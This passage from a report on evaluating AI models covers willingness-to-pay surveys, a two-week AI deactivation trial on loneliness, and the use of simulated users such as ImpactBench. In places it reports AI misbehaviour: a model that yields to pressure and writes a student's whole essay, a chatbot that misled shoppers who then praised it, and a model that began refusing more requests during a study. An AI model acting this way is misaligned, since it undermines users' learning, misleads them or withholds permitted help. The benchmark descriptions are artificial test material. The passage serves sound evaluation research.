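In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with seven sums from $1 to $500, asking 1,491 users in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks the results on a web page of the same name, which adds a survey from July 2026.

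| Survey | Average for a month | Median | Total for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $98 | About $3 | $97 billion |
| July 2025 | $98 | $3.39 | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | $124.50 | $11.48 | $172 billion |
| July 2026 | Slightly lower than in March | – | $183 billion |

The total rose after March only because more people were using AI. The medians are less certain than they look, since parts of the 2026 paper give $2.27 for July 2025 instead of $3.39.

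Averages are so far above medians because a minority of users value these tools very highly. Imagine ten users, of whom six would give up the tools for $3, two would do so for $100 and two would refuse even $500. If a researcher counts the last two at $500 each, the average is about $122 and the median is $3. With a limit of $250, the average would fall to $72. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use a limit of $500, which 12% of users refused in March 2026, so they may underestimate the total. But the typical user values the tools at far less than the average.

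People may also answer carelessly if they will never have to give anything up, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge. This can bias the results in either direction. Collis reports that people valued Facebook 3.5 times as highly when the choice was real. *PRISM-X* (2026) shows how to make such a choice real. Participants named the most they would pay for a week's subscription to each of four assistants, and the researchers picked one assistant at random. Anyone whose bid at least matched the cost of providing it could buy it at cost. A participant's best bid was therefore her true value, because if she valued the subscription at £5 but bid £2, she might miss one costing £3, and if she bid £8, she might have to pay £7.

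A real payment still wouldn't capture every effect on her life. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their measure is not a full account of welfare and leaves out "digital addiction" and gains or losses of expertise.

### What happened when people gave up AI for two weeks

To find such effects, researchers can take the assistant away and measure other parts of people's lives. Zhao, Wang and colleagues ran such a trial from May to July 2026 with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026). They randomly assigned 306 to go without AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 addresses of AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

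About 84% of participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Even so, the group that gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than the other group.

| Outcome | Effect of two weeks without AI, in standard deviations | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
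| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No |
| Time spent working each day | −0.05 | No |
| Loneliness two weeks after the trial | −0.16 | Yes |
| Feeling competent, two weeks after | +0.18 | Yes |

A difference of 0.10 standard deviations is small. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, the average person without AI was less lonely than about 54% of the comparison group. Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on emotional state or on wider psychological wellbeing. The gain in feelings of competence appeared only at the later follow-up, which gives some support to Mitchell and colleagues' argument.

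One likely explanation is that people asked each other for help instead. Some participants described getting recipes from family or ideas from colleagues. But participants explicitly mentioned turning to people in place of AI in only 7.7% of the two-week group's written answers, and they reported little or no change in their social lives in 42.3%. The drop in loneliness was larger among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but no larger among those who used it for more time each day.

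The result should be treated with caution for several reasons. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness, so some may have given the answers they thought researchers expected. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this and got similar results, but an adjustment can't fully correct for unknown reasons for leaving. They had planned the sample to detect an effect of 0.3, and the effect they found was much smaller, so the result needs repeating. About 19% of those in the two-week group who finished broke the rules, which probably made the effect look smaller. OpenAI helped pay participants through a research grant but had no role in the study.

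The trial also left out anyone who wouldn't give up AI for $40 a week. In Collis's 2024 survey, more than a quarter of users would have refused $150 to give it up for a month, so the people who value assistants most were probably missing. Zhao and colleagues measured how long participants worked but not how well, so their results can't show what people lost by doing without AI. For example, a shop owner in the two-week group might have enjoyed talking to her sister about cash flow but sent the bank a worse forecast.

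Not every AI product makes people lonelier. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which a wellbeing tool for students slightly reduced their loneliness and slightly increased their sense of belonging. The tool was designed to do this, and a general assistant that answers every question by itself may have the opposite effect.

### Who decides whether she is better off?

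Users' judgments of an assistant can conflict with its effects on them, which complicates Vargo and Lusch's axiom that the beneficiary determines value. Users say they are satisfied, and on average they would want over $100 to go without AI for a month, yet giving it up seems to make some of them less lonely. In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, people praised a chatbot that had misled them. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, users more often approved of responses that risked distorting their beliefs or choices.

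There are good reasons to defer to the user anyway. The shop owner may know that she sees less of her sister and think the workshop is worth it. A loneliness scale doesn't measure how much each matters to her, and the researcher who chose the scale doesn't have to live with the result. Kiresuk and Sherman's colleagues made this complaint about giving every patient the same personality questionnaire, the Multiphasic. "I'm not trying to cure his Multiphasic!" one of them said. Sharma and colleagues argue that people must discover their own values, and that an assistant risks disempowering a user when it replaces her value judgements with its own, however good its intentions. An evaluator who overrules her for her own good also risks disempowering her.

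But she can judge only from her own experience, which doesn't include the life she would have had without the assistant. She can tell how lonely she is this month but not how lonely she would have been. She wouldn't notice a change of 0.10 standard deviations among her ordinary good and bad weeks, and Zhao and colleagues could detect it only by comparing hundreds of people. Trials that measure outcomes such as money, time and unaided skill have the same advantage, because nobody has to guess what would have happened otherwise.

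The payment a user would demand to give up the assistant can also misstate what she has gained from it, if using it has changed what she can do alone. Suppose her wellbeing is 100 with the assistant, would be 70 if she lost it tomorrow, and would have been 90 if she had never used it. Her payment would reflect the 30 points she would lose, although she is only 10 points better off for having used the assistant.

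loss from giving it up now = 100 − 70 = 30

gain from having had it = 100 − 90 = 10

If she would have been at 105 without ever using it, the assistant has left her 5 points worse off, but she would still demand a payment worth 30 points to give it up. That demand would be rational, because she can't go back and choose never to use it. A high willingness to accept may therefore mean that the assistant is useful, that she has come to depend on it, or both.

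Much of this conflict, though, is not between the user and an outside judge, because the loneliness scores in Zhao and colleagues' trial came from users, just as satisfaction ratings do. Loneliness is the sort of lived experience that Vargo and Lusch's axiom is about, but users can't reliably report how much of it the assistant caused. The axiom seems defensible if it makes the user the authority on what matters to her and how her life feels, but not on causes. Researchers can then use a randomised comparison to estimate the assistant's effect without deciding for her what to value.

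This suggests asking for her judgement later, once she knows more. After a year, an evaluator could show the shop owner how she did on her own goals and how people with the assistant fared on average compared with people without it, then ask whether she would choose it again. Her answer would be better than a rating given straight after a conversation, because she would have seen the results and could weigh them herself. People in the two-week group were partly in this position, having recently lived both with and without AI. Two weeks after the trial, they reported using AI less than the other group did. But among participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference between the groups was not significant, so it isn't clear that the two-week group had changed their habits.

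The user's later judgement can be wrong too. She may defend a choice because she made it, and she may never get the evidence to judge some things, such as whether another type of loan would have suited her better. The problem is harder when the assistant has changed the beliefs or values she judges by. If a chatbot has confirmed someone's fears of persecution, she may still praise it a year later, and showing her statistics is unlikely to help. In such cases, an evaluator should give more weight to whether her beliefs are true than to her approval.

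In ordinary cases, a sensible compromise is to let the user choose what counts and have someone else measure it. Goal attainment scaling works roughly this way when the person sets her own goals. The evaluator should also measure a few possible side effects in every user, such as loneliness, debt and loss of skill, because few people who ask for help with a forecast would list avoiding these as a goal. Drug trials record side effects for the same reason, and a patient who learns of them may still decide to take the drug.

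If the shop owner hears that people with the assistant see a little less of their friends, and still prefers to keep it, the evaluator has little reason to count her as worse off. But she may prefer to keep it because she believes it got her the loan. If owners without the assistant got loans just as often, the evaluator should tell her that before asking again whether she wants to keep it.

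## Can simulated users stand in for real ones?

Trials with real people are slow and expensive, so many developers test with simulated users, language models that play the part of a person talking to the assistant. A simulated user is available at any hour and can begin the same conversation a thousand times. It also reduces the need for sensitive data about real people, as *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) points out.

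*Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations*, an online essay on these methods, argues that researchers still need simulated users, despite their faults, because records of real conversations contain only what happened. If last year's assistant drafted a shop owner's loan application without first asking about her winter sales, the record can't show how she would have answered.

To simulate the shop owner, a researcher writes instructions that tell a model who she is, what she wants and what she knows, including her winter sales. The assistant sees only what the simulated owner types. Researchers often tell the simulated owner to be vague at first, so the assistant has to ask for details. The two models exchange messages until they finish or reach a limit, and then an LLM judge or an automatic check grades the result.

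### ImpactBench

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test of this kind relevant to users' learning and independence. The MIT Media Lab led the work.

1. A language model drafts metrics from existing benchmarks and experts' proposals, and researchers review them. Each metric names one behaviour. The 460 positive metrics describe behaviour the assistant should show, and the 349 negative ones describe behaviour it should avoid.
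2. Another model writes three situations for each metric and adapts each to a teenager and an adult.
3. Claude Sonnet 5 plays the user for up to six turns. It has a secret aim, which is to make the assistant fail, and it makes certain moves at set points.
4. GPT-5.6 Luna reads the conversation and judges whether the behaviour occurred.

Running six scenarios for each of the 809 metrics on ten models produces 48,540 conversations. In one example, a learner can't decide between a design course and a programming course and asks the assistant to choose. At the third turn, the learner might mention that enrolment closes soon. The assistant passes if it still invites the learner to weigh the options.

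Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had experts check samples from most stages.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Scenarios that experts on the team rated good or very good | 75.9% |
| Simulated users they rated somewhat or very realistic | 81.4% |
| Verdicts they agreed with | 80.5% (6.9% disagreed, the rest unsure) |
| Conversations that got the same verdict three times | 82.5% |
| Verdicts that matched the majority of outside experts | 83.3% |
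| Outside experts' assessments that found the examples an adequate test | 60.6% |

The 83.3% seems to come from only four metrics, since only those had several outside expert reviewers each. The reviewers also disagreed with one another, most of all about whether an assistant had given a learner the right kind of support. The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, graded its own conversations as well as the other models'. It and GPT-5.6 Terra, a model from the same company, took the top two places in the pooled results. Those rankings may be accurate, but a judge from another company would be a useful check.

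Across all metrics, the models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of conversations and avoided the undesirable behaviour in 53.1%, but they did much worse on learning.

| Area | Positive metrics passed | Negative metrics passed |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and skill development | 45.9% | 16.3% |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| Creativity | 80.5% | 36.1% |
| Privacy and security | 80.6% | 72.8% |

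In about five out of six ImpactBench learning conversations designed to tempt a model into doing the learner's work, or something similar, the model did so. In one, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis statement and an outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, but under pressure it wrote the whole essay and called it "ready to paste in".

These rates don't estimate what happens in ordinary use, because the simulated user was trying to cause a failure. Experts rated the pressure as significant or extreme in 70.9% of the conversations they sampled. Some of the failures are debatable. When a simulated user torn between two jobs demanded a definite answer, GPT-5.6 Terra replied, "Turn down this offer." ImpactBench counts this as taking over the user's decision, but a real person might have wanted a frank opinion. All ten models failed every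 negative test in one group of metrics, about intruding on users' planning, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say they need to audit the scoring before attributing those failures to the models.

The more basic limit is that simulated users can't learn anything from these conversations. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues stress that passing a metric doesn't show that users become more independent or better learners. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* calls linking the scores to real outcomes "an essential next step". Researchers have some reason to expect a link, since the Turkish pupils whose tutor gave hints avoided the losses of those whose tutor gave answers. But Lee and Park found that the level of help did little to predict students' later marks, so researchers would have to test the link for each behaviour.

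### Does more effort from the user pay off?

ImpactBench checks for particular behaviours, but a developer may also want to know whether a user's time is well spent. In *Scaling Collaborative Effort with Agents*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose collaborative effort scaling, which plots the usefulness of an assistant's work against the user's involvement. With a good collaborator, the curve should keep rising for as long as the user has something to add.

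They take three measures from the curve and average each over many tasks. Suppose an expert scores the shop owner's application after every round with the assistant.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 60 | 60 | 60 | 84 | 82 |

overall utility = best score in any round = 84

refinement gain = best score − score of the first draft = 84 − 60 = 24

usability drop = score when an impatient user stops − score at the end = 60 − 82 = −22

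The usability drop depends on how many rounds without progress the user will tolerate. Here she tolerates two, so she gives up after the third round and never sees the improvement in the fourth.

An earlier version of the paper, *Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators* (2025), reports a test of these measures in Collaborative Gym, a software environment in which an assistant and a simulated user share a task. The environment tracks their work, passes messages between them and defines what each may do, such as search a database or edit the document. Either can act without waiting for the other.

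The assistant's task was to plan a trip. GPT-4o played the traveller, who had preferences the assistant didn't know at the start, such as a budget or a favourite cuisine. GPT-4o also rated the assistant's progress after each round, and these ratings determined when an impatient traveller would have left. A language model scored each version of the plan for common sense and for meeting the traveller's requirements. The table gives the results, out of 100, for the simpler of two collaborative designs.

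| Model | Working alone | First draft with user | Final plan | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.0 Sonnet | 61.7 | 64.3 | 67.2 | 68.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.2 | 39.6 | 44.1 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4o | 51.8 | 48.3 | 47.9 | 50.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.2 | 49.8 | 49.6 | 53.4 |

Scores levelled off after about five rounds. Working with the user helped Claude 4.0 Sonnet, made little difference to Llama and slightly hurt GPT-4o, which tended to get stuck repeating the same actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much worse with a user than alone. In the second design, the assistant first considered whether to involve the user, which raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's final score from 44.1 to 63.7. Claude 4.0 Sonnet's final score hardly changed, but its usability drop grew from 13.8 to 23.2 points, so an impatient traveller would have lost more.

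The refinement gain can mislead because it compares the first score with the best one, which can never be lower. GPT-4o's plans ended slightly worse than they began, yet its refinement gain was 2.4 points. A traveller would benefit from that gain only if she recognised the best version and kept it. Evaluators should therefore also report the final score minus the first.

Effort is harder to simulate than usefulness. Shen and colleagues measured it by the number of rounds and, in a further analysis, by how much text each side wrote. Plans tended to be best when neither side wrote far more than the other, though difficult trips may have required more from the traveller. They acknowledge that effort also includes confusion and mental strain, which counting rounds doesn't measure. The method is of more lasting interest than the scores, because the models were much weaker than today's.

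### Training on simulated conversations

Developers can use simulated users to train assistants as well as to test them. The usual training rewards each response by itself, which favours an immediate draft over a question. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead reward a response for the conversation it leads to:

reward for a response = average score of the simulated conversations that could follow

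conversation score = success at the task + engagement − penalty for length

Suppose the assistant could either draft the shop owner's forecast or first ask whether her sales vary by season. The developer simulates three continuations of each. The simulated owner has to correct the draft, so its continuations score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, an average of 0.5. The question's continuations score 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, so the question gets 0.8 although it contains no forecast. Wu and colleagues simulated only a few turns ahead to save computation.

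They trained a small Llama model this way, with GPT-4o-mini as the user. In simulated tests on writing, coding and maths, it did 18.5% better on the tasks than the best untrained alternative. This is a relative gain from a low base. In maths, for instance, the best version solved 16.5% of problems, up from 12.5%.

Wu and colleagues then had 201 real people write a blog post, story or personal statement with the trained model, the original model, or the original model instructed to ask questions. Users of the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than users of the original and spent 10.4% less time. They rated their own documents 8.5 out of 10 on average, and 56.9% rated theirs 9 or higher, compared with 39.3% of those using the original. Instructing the original model to ask questions worked less well than training it, and one participant complained that it asked the same ones "over and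 over".

This is encouraging, because a benefit learned from simulated users carried over to real ones. But people rated their own work right after the conversation, so their ratings may not reflect what a reader would think of it. The trained model also asked too many questions in some settings. On a separate set of questions about short stories, it failed to answer directly 28% of the time when the question was clear, compared with 4% for GPT-4o. The shop owner might mind answering needless questions, even though a simulated user doesn't.

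### Do simulated users behave like people?

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of real and simulated users. In the study, 451 people and 31 simulated users worked through the same 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order, with the same AI agent. When GPT-4o played the customer, its messages differed from people's in several ways.

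| Share of messages | People | GPT-4o as the user |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to supply names, dates and order numbers all at once, whereas real people gave less information and complained more when something went wrong. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for the agent, which completed 63.6% of tasks with real people but up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

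Zhou and colleagues combined behaviour, task results and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0. More capable models weren't reliably more lifelike. When the researchers instructed one simulator to imitate the human habits they had found, some of its behaviour improved but its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

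Simulated users' opinions are also a poor substitute for those of real users. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more humanlike than people did, by 55% of the length of the scale, and reported much greater willingness to use it again. The benchmark's automatic check doesn't solve the problem, because people thought 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures had succeeded. People may have missed some real errors, but the check also rejects valid solutions that its designers didn't foresee.

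The choice of simulator can also change the result. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), the same agent completed 67.0% of retail tasks when one model simulated the customer and 75.9% when another did. A developer who switched simulators between tests could mistake this difference for an improvement in the agent.

Seshadri and colleagues also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks, chosen so that the agent's success rate with a simulated user ranged evenly from 0% to 100%. Its average success rate was therefore 50% with the simulated user, and it was 45.2% with Americans. These averages are fairly close because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. On the tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated user, it succeeded with 30.8% of Americans, and on those where it had succeeded 60% of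 the time, it succeeded with only 39.0%. Some of this difference is probably chance, because the researchers sorted tasks by only five simulated attempts each, and an agent that fails a task five times may succeed on the sixth attempt.

A single average also hides which users are having trouble. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the gap remained after adjustments for age, education and experience with AI. A developer who tested only with the simulated user would have missed this gap.

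### Learning from real users' messages

Simulators may improve if researchers train them on real users' messages. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users, then asked 283 people to compare the results. LLM judges gave the assistant trained with an ordinary role-playing model higher scores for its conversations with that simulator, but people preferred it to the untrained version only 51% of the time. They preferred the assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages 58% of the time.

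The first result seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' success with a role-playing simulator. The two studies used different models, tasks and rewards, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. Learning from real messages doesn't always produce a good simulator. Zhou and colleagues tested four simulators built to imitate people, and none beat the best general-purpose models. One, which had learned from real users' messages, sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent instead of playing the user.

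*SimulatorArena* (2025) is more optimistic, describing simulated users as an effective, low-cost substitute for people in evaluating conversations. Zhou and colleagues report that it found simulators agree better with human ratings when given a profile of the user to imitate. Its conclusions may hold for the chat tasks it studied but not for customer service. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare many assistants, then checking the ranking with people on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. This seems sensible, provided the developer treats the simulated success rate as specific to that simulator, not as a forecast of success with real users.

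### What a simulation leaves out

Even a simulated user that wrote exactly like a person would lack much of what determines whether an assistant helps. The shop owner, for example, let an invented sales figure stand because she was tired. A researcher can tell a model to write like a tired person, but the model won't get tired from reading a long forecast.

A simulated user may also understand too much. In Planorama, people often failed even with sound instructions, and a model's own success with a plan didn't reliably predict whether the plan helped them. A simulated owner also doesn't have to repay the loan. The comparisons above can't show how much having something to lose matters, because Zhou's and Seshadri's human participants were also following instructions to play a customer and had no flight or order of their own at stake.

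These gaps affect some of the quantities in this report more than others.

| Quantity | Could a simulation measure it? |
|---|---|
| The assistant's behaviour, such as whether it asks about winter sales | Yes, under the conditions the researcher sets |
| Quality of the joint result | Yes for the simulated pair, but a claim about people needs a check with people |
| User contribution | Partly. It can show whether the assistant uses facts it receives, but not which facts people would mention |
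| Over-reliance | Only if the simulator accepts false figures as often as people do, which researchers would have to establish first |
| Human augmentation and synergy | Not alone, because both require a real person's unaided score |
| Value-in-use | No, though it can check whether a result meets goals written in advance |
| Dependence | No, because the simulated user has no human skill to lose |

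Synergy is easy to mismeasure with a simulated user. If a researcher asks the simulator to write the loan application without help, the score reflects the language model's ability, and the model may be better at forecasts than the shop owner. Using the owner's real unaided score doesn't fully solve this, because the simulated owner may still explain her business more clearly than she would.

Researchers can build some learning into a simulation. Saracay and colleagues did this with simulated shoppers who formed preferences only after seeing examples or an explanation. Researchers could also program a simulated shop owner to forget a little about forecasting each time the assistant does it for her, but a withdrawal test on her would only measure the rate of forgetting they chose.

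## What would an evaluation of co-created value look like in practice?

A developer who has used simulated users to narrow the choice to two assistants still needs real people to find out which one serves a shop owner better. The design below compares assistants A and B on the loan application. It is original to this reference, nobody has run it, and all the results for A and B are invented. The closest published design is in Christoph Trattner's *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, which proposes testing whether people who practise checking claims with AI can later check new claims without it.

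### The design

The participants are small-business owners who have never written a cash-flow forecast and expect to apply for a bank loan within a few months. The study has four stages.

1. The researcher copies each owner's monthly accounts and asks her to write a forecast for a fictional firm without AI. The owner sets up to three goals, using goal attainment scaling, and lists the decisions she wants to make herself.
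2. The researcher groups owners by their mark on that forecast and their experience with AI, then randomly divides each group between assistant A, assistant B and no assistant.
3. Over four weeks, every owner writes her own application and two more for fictional firms. Owners without an assistant can use anything else they normally would, such as the bank's guidance.
4. Six weeks later, every owner writes a forecast for a new fictional firm without AI, and looks for a mistake in a finished one. The researcher also asks what the bank decided and scores her goals.

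A and B also write the same applications by themselves, once from a one-line request and once from the full accounts.

Two lending experts score all the work out of 100 without knowing who wrote it. They have the accounts, so they deduct marks from an application that wrongly spreads sales evenly over the year, however well written it is. The researcher waits until the owner has sent her application before asking about plans such as hiring, because an earlier question might remind her to mention them. Because the firms are fictional, the researcher can plant a false sales figure in an assistant's draft, which would be unethical in a real application. Unlike the participants in Liu and colleagues' study, owners know from the start that they will have to work alone at the end, so some may study for the test.

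The transcripts show how the owners worked. The researcher records whether the assistant asked about seasonal sales, which facts came from the owner and what the owner changed after copying the text. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to also count how often owners explain their thinking and how often they ask outright for the solution. In that study, 250 people worked on a Connect Four or Othello puzzle with an assistant that knew the best move, then worked on similar puzzles alone. People who explained their thinking to the assistant tended to do better alone (a correlation of 0.36), and people who asked outright for the solution tended to do worse (−0.22). Stronger players may have had more thoughts to explain, so these counts can help interpret a result but can't replace the final test.

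Learning for Sustainability's *How do we know whether AI is improving the work?* suggests tracing one important issue from the AI's output into later decisions. In its example, an accurate summary of a consultation reduces a disagreement to a short qualification, and the disagreement then disappears from the next agenda and the final decision. In the follow-up interview, the researcher could trace the January sales figure from the accounts to the draft, the application and the loan officer's questions.

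| Part | Question it answers | On a small budget |
|---|---|---|
| Group with no assistant | Is either assistant better than none, and does either cause dependence? | Drop only if the choice is strictly between A and B |
| Assistants working alone | Is there synergy? | Keep, since it needs no participants |
| First unaided forecast | Did the groups start out alike? | Keep, because it reduces the number of owners needed |
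| Goals set beforehand | Did the owner get what she wanted? | Keep, perhaps with one goal |
| Transcripts | What did the owner contribute? | Read a random sample of 50 |
| Planted false figure | Do owners over-rely on the assistant? | Drop |
| Unaided test after six weeks | Can the owner still do the work? | Keep |
| Interview about the loan | Is she better off? | Replace with a short survey |

A larger study could add owners who write no applications during the four weeks. Trattner's invented example shows why. In it, people later score 70% after practising with AI, 70% after practising without it and 60% after no practice. The AI looks useless compared with ordinary practice but helpful compared with none. The comparison with no practice is the relevant one for an owner who would otherwise have paid an accountant.

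### Choosing between A and B

Suppose the average marks are as follows.

| Group | Applications in the four weeks | Unaided test six weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 90 | 44 |
| Assistant B | 82 | 58 |
| No assistant | 50 | 50 |

Which assistant is better depends on how often an owner will have to work alone. If p is the share of her future applications that she must write unaided, her average mark will be:

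with A: 90(1 − p) + 44p = 90 − 46p

with B: 82(1 − p) + 58p = 82 − 24p

A and B are equal when 8 = 22p, so B is better once p exceeds about 36%. A is better for an owner who can always use the assistant, giving her 90 instead of 82. If she has to write half her applications alone, B is better, averaging 70 against A's 67. B is better than having no assistant at any value of p, but A is worse than having none once p exceeds 87%.

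An output score compares 90 with 82 and leaves out p, so A scores higher for every owner, including one who will never have an assistant again. Scoring the assistants' solo work would have the same problem. Similarly, in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people's performance with AI systematically overestimated how well they did later without it.

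Only 6 points of the 46-point drop for A's users are dependence, because they score 44 on the final test and owners who never had an assistant score 50. The other 40 points are human augmentation, which anyone loses when the assistant is absent. B's users drop by 24 points, which is 32 points of augmentation minus the 8 points by which they now beat owners who never had an assistant.

The formula treats all applications as equally important, but the ones an owner has to handle alone may matter more. If one application in ten is unassisted, each would have to matter about five times as much as an assisted one for B to be the better choice. The formula also assumes that her unaided ability stays at its six-week level. If A's users continue to lose ability, the point at which B becomes the better choice will fall below 36%, and a later test would be needed to detect this.

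### How many owners the study needs

The number of owners depends mainly on the smallest difference the researcher wants to be able to detect. For the final test, the number needed in each group is:

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × s² × (1 − r²) / D²

Here D is the smallest difference that matters, s is the standard deviation of the marks, and r is the correlation between an owner's first unaided mark and her last. The values of z₁ and z₂ come from the bell curve and depend on how strict the researcher is about false alarms and missed effects.

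An 8-point difference seems a reasonable minimum, because it could separate an application the bank accepts from one it sends back. There is little evidence about how widely the marks would vary. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), the standard deviations on an unaided quiz were 15 and 17 points out of 100. Business owners are probably more varied than students, so the calculation uses a standard deviation of 20. It also assumes that r is 0.5.

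*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI, instead of the usual 0.05, because early false positives could mislead a young field. That makes z₁ 2.807. For an 80% chance of detecting a true 8-point difference, z₂ is 0.842. Then:

n = 2 × 3.649² × 400 × 0.75 / 64 ≈ 125

Some owners won't return for the final test. If 80% do, the researcher has to recruit 157 per group (125/0.8, rounded up), or 471 in all. Other assumptions give quite different totals.

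| What changes | Owners who finish, per group | Owners recruited, three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 125 | 471 |
| Significance threshold of 0.05 | 74 | 279 |
| No first unaided forecast | 167 | 627 |
| Only 70% return | 125 | 537 |
| Smallest difference of 6 points | 222 | 834 |

Even 471 people would be a large study for this field. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* about trials of how AI affects human performance, and the median trial they discussed had 110 participants. A developer who only wants to choose between A and B could drop the group without an assistant and recruit 314 people.

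The basic version would probably detect B's 14-point lead on the final test, but have only about an even chance of showing that A's users had lost 6 points compared with the group without an assistant. A researcher who mainly wants to know whether A causes dependence therefore needs the version with 834 owners. Testing whether the answer differs between beginners and experienced borrowers takes about four times the basic sample, or nearly 1,900 owners.

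The 36% figure is also imprecise. With 125 owners finishing in each group, A's 8-point lead and B's 14-point lead each have a margin of error of about 4 points, so the true tipping point could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 50%. This calculation omits the error that arises because some fictional firms are harder to forecast than others. Trattner recommends simulating the whole study beforehand with varied participants and test items. The researcher should at least use several firms and rotate them between groups.

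### What dropouts do to the final test

Recruiting extra owners restores the sample size, but the results can still be biased if the people who drop out differ from those who return. Suppose A's users would average 44 if all of them took the final test, but those who feel least able to forecast stay away. The 80% who return average 48, and the missing 20% would have averaged 28. If B's dropouts are typical of its users, B still scores 58. A then looks better for having discouraged its weakest users from returning, because B's lead appears to be 10 points instead of 14 and the tipping point rises from 36% to 44%.

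This can happen even when dropout rates are equal, as in the example, where both groups lost 20%. In practice, the rates often differ. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a repeated-session trial with 1,400 Americans in which 15.7% of people in the AI groups and 10% of those without AI failed to finish. The difference was not statistically significant, but the AI groups had 12 sessions to complete, while the others had two surveys.

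The researcher can compare the first forecasts of owners who left with those of owners who stayed, and calculate how unusual the missing owners would have to be to change the conclusion. If B leads by 10 points among the observed owners and 20% of each group is missing, B's missing owners would have to score 40 points below A's to cancel the lead. That is unlikely, so B would still have the advantage on the final test. The tipping point is less reliable, since dropouts moved it by 8 percentage points in the example.

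### Refusals, updates and rewritten goals

Many owners may refuse to join a study that could leave them without AI for four weeks. METR (2026) had this problem with software developers, one of whom compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which it thinks made the problem worse. One developer who joined completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

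METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments. It is also considering assigning tasks, so that people can't hold back the ones they want to use AI for. This design has a similar advantage because it randomises people instead of tasks, but it may put more people off joining. A researcher could reduce refusals by offering the assistant to the comparison group afterwards. Owners who still refuse could use the assistant of their choice and take the same tests. Their results would show how they differ from the owners who joined, but not what the assistant caused. Refusals affect the comparison between A and B least, because owners in those groups have to work alone only in the tests.

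Some owners in the group without an assistant will use one anyway. If a fifth of them secretly used an assistant as good as A, the group would average 58 instead of 50, and A's augmentation would appear to be 32 points instead of 40. The main analysis should still keep everyone in their original group. People who break the rule may be keener or more desperate than the rest, so moving them into an AI group, as *Echoes of AI* (2025) did with a programmer who admitted to using AI, undoes the random assignment. Some of the experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggest an amnesty at the end, so that participants can admit to using AI without losing their pay and the researcher can at least estimate how common it was.

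The assistants may also change. One of these experts found that a model began refusing more requests during a study, although its name stayed the same. If every participant uses the same assistant and gets the update at the same time, the comparison with people who have no AI may still be fair, though the result now applies to a changing product. Updating only A is worse for this design because it could create or remove a difference from B. The researcher should get a fixed version from each developer, or at least start all the groups together and record the date of every change.

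Both products may be out of date by the time the results arrive. The results would stay useful for longer if A and B were the same model with different instructions, for example one told to draft at once and the other told to ask about sales first. The study would then test a way of helping that developers could also use in later models.

Owners can revise their goals as long as the researcher scores both versions. It is riskier for the researcher to change her main outcome. A study with eight independent outcomes and a significance threshold of 0.05 has a 34% chance of finding at least one false difference between two equally good assistants. If the researcher can choose the main outcome afterwards, she can present that difference as the one she set out to test. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises registering the main outcome before collecting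 data, and reporting both analyses if it has to change.

### When developers train on the measure

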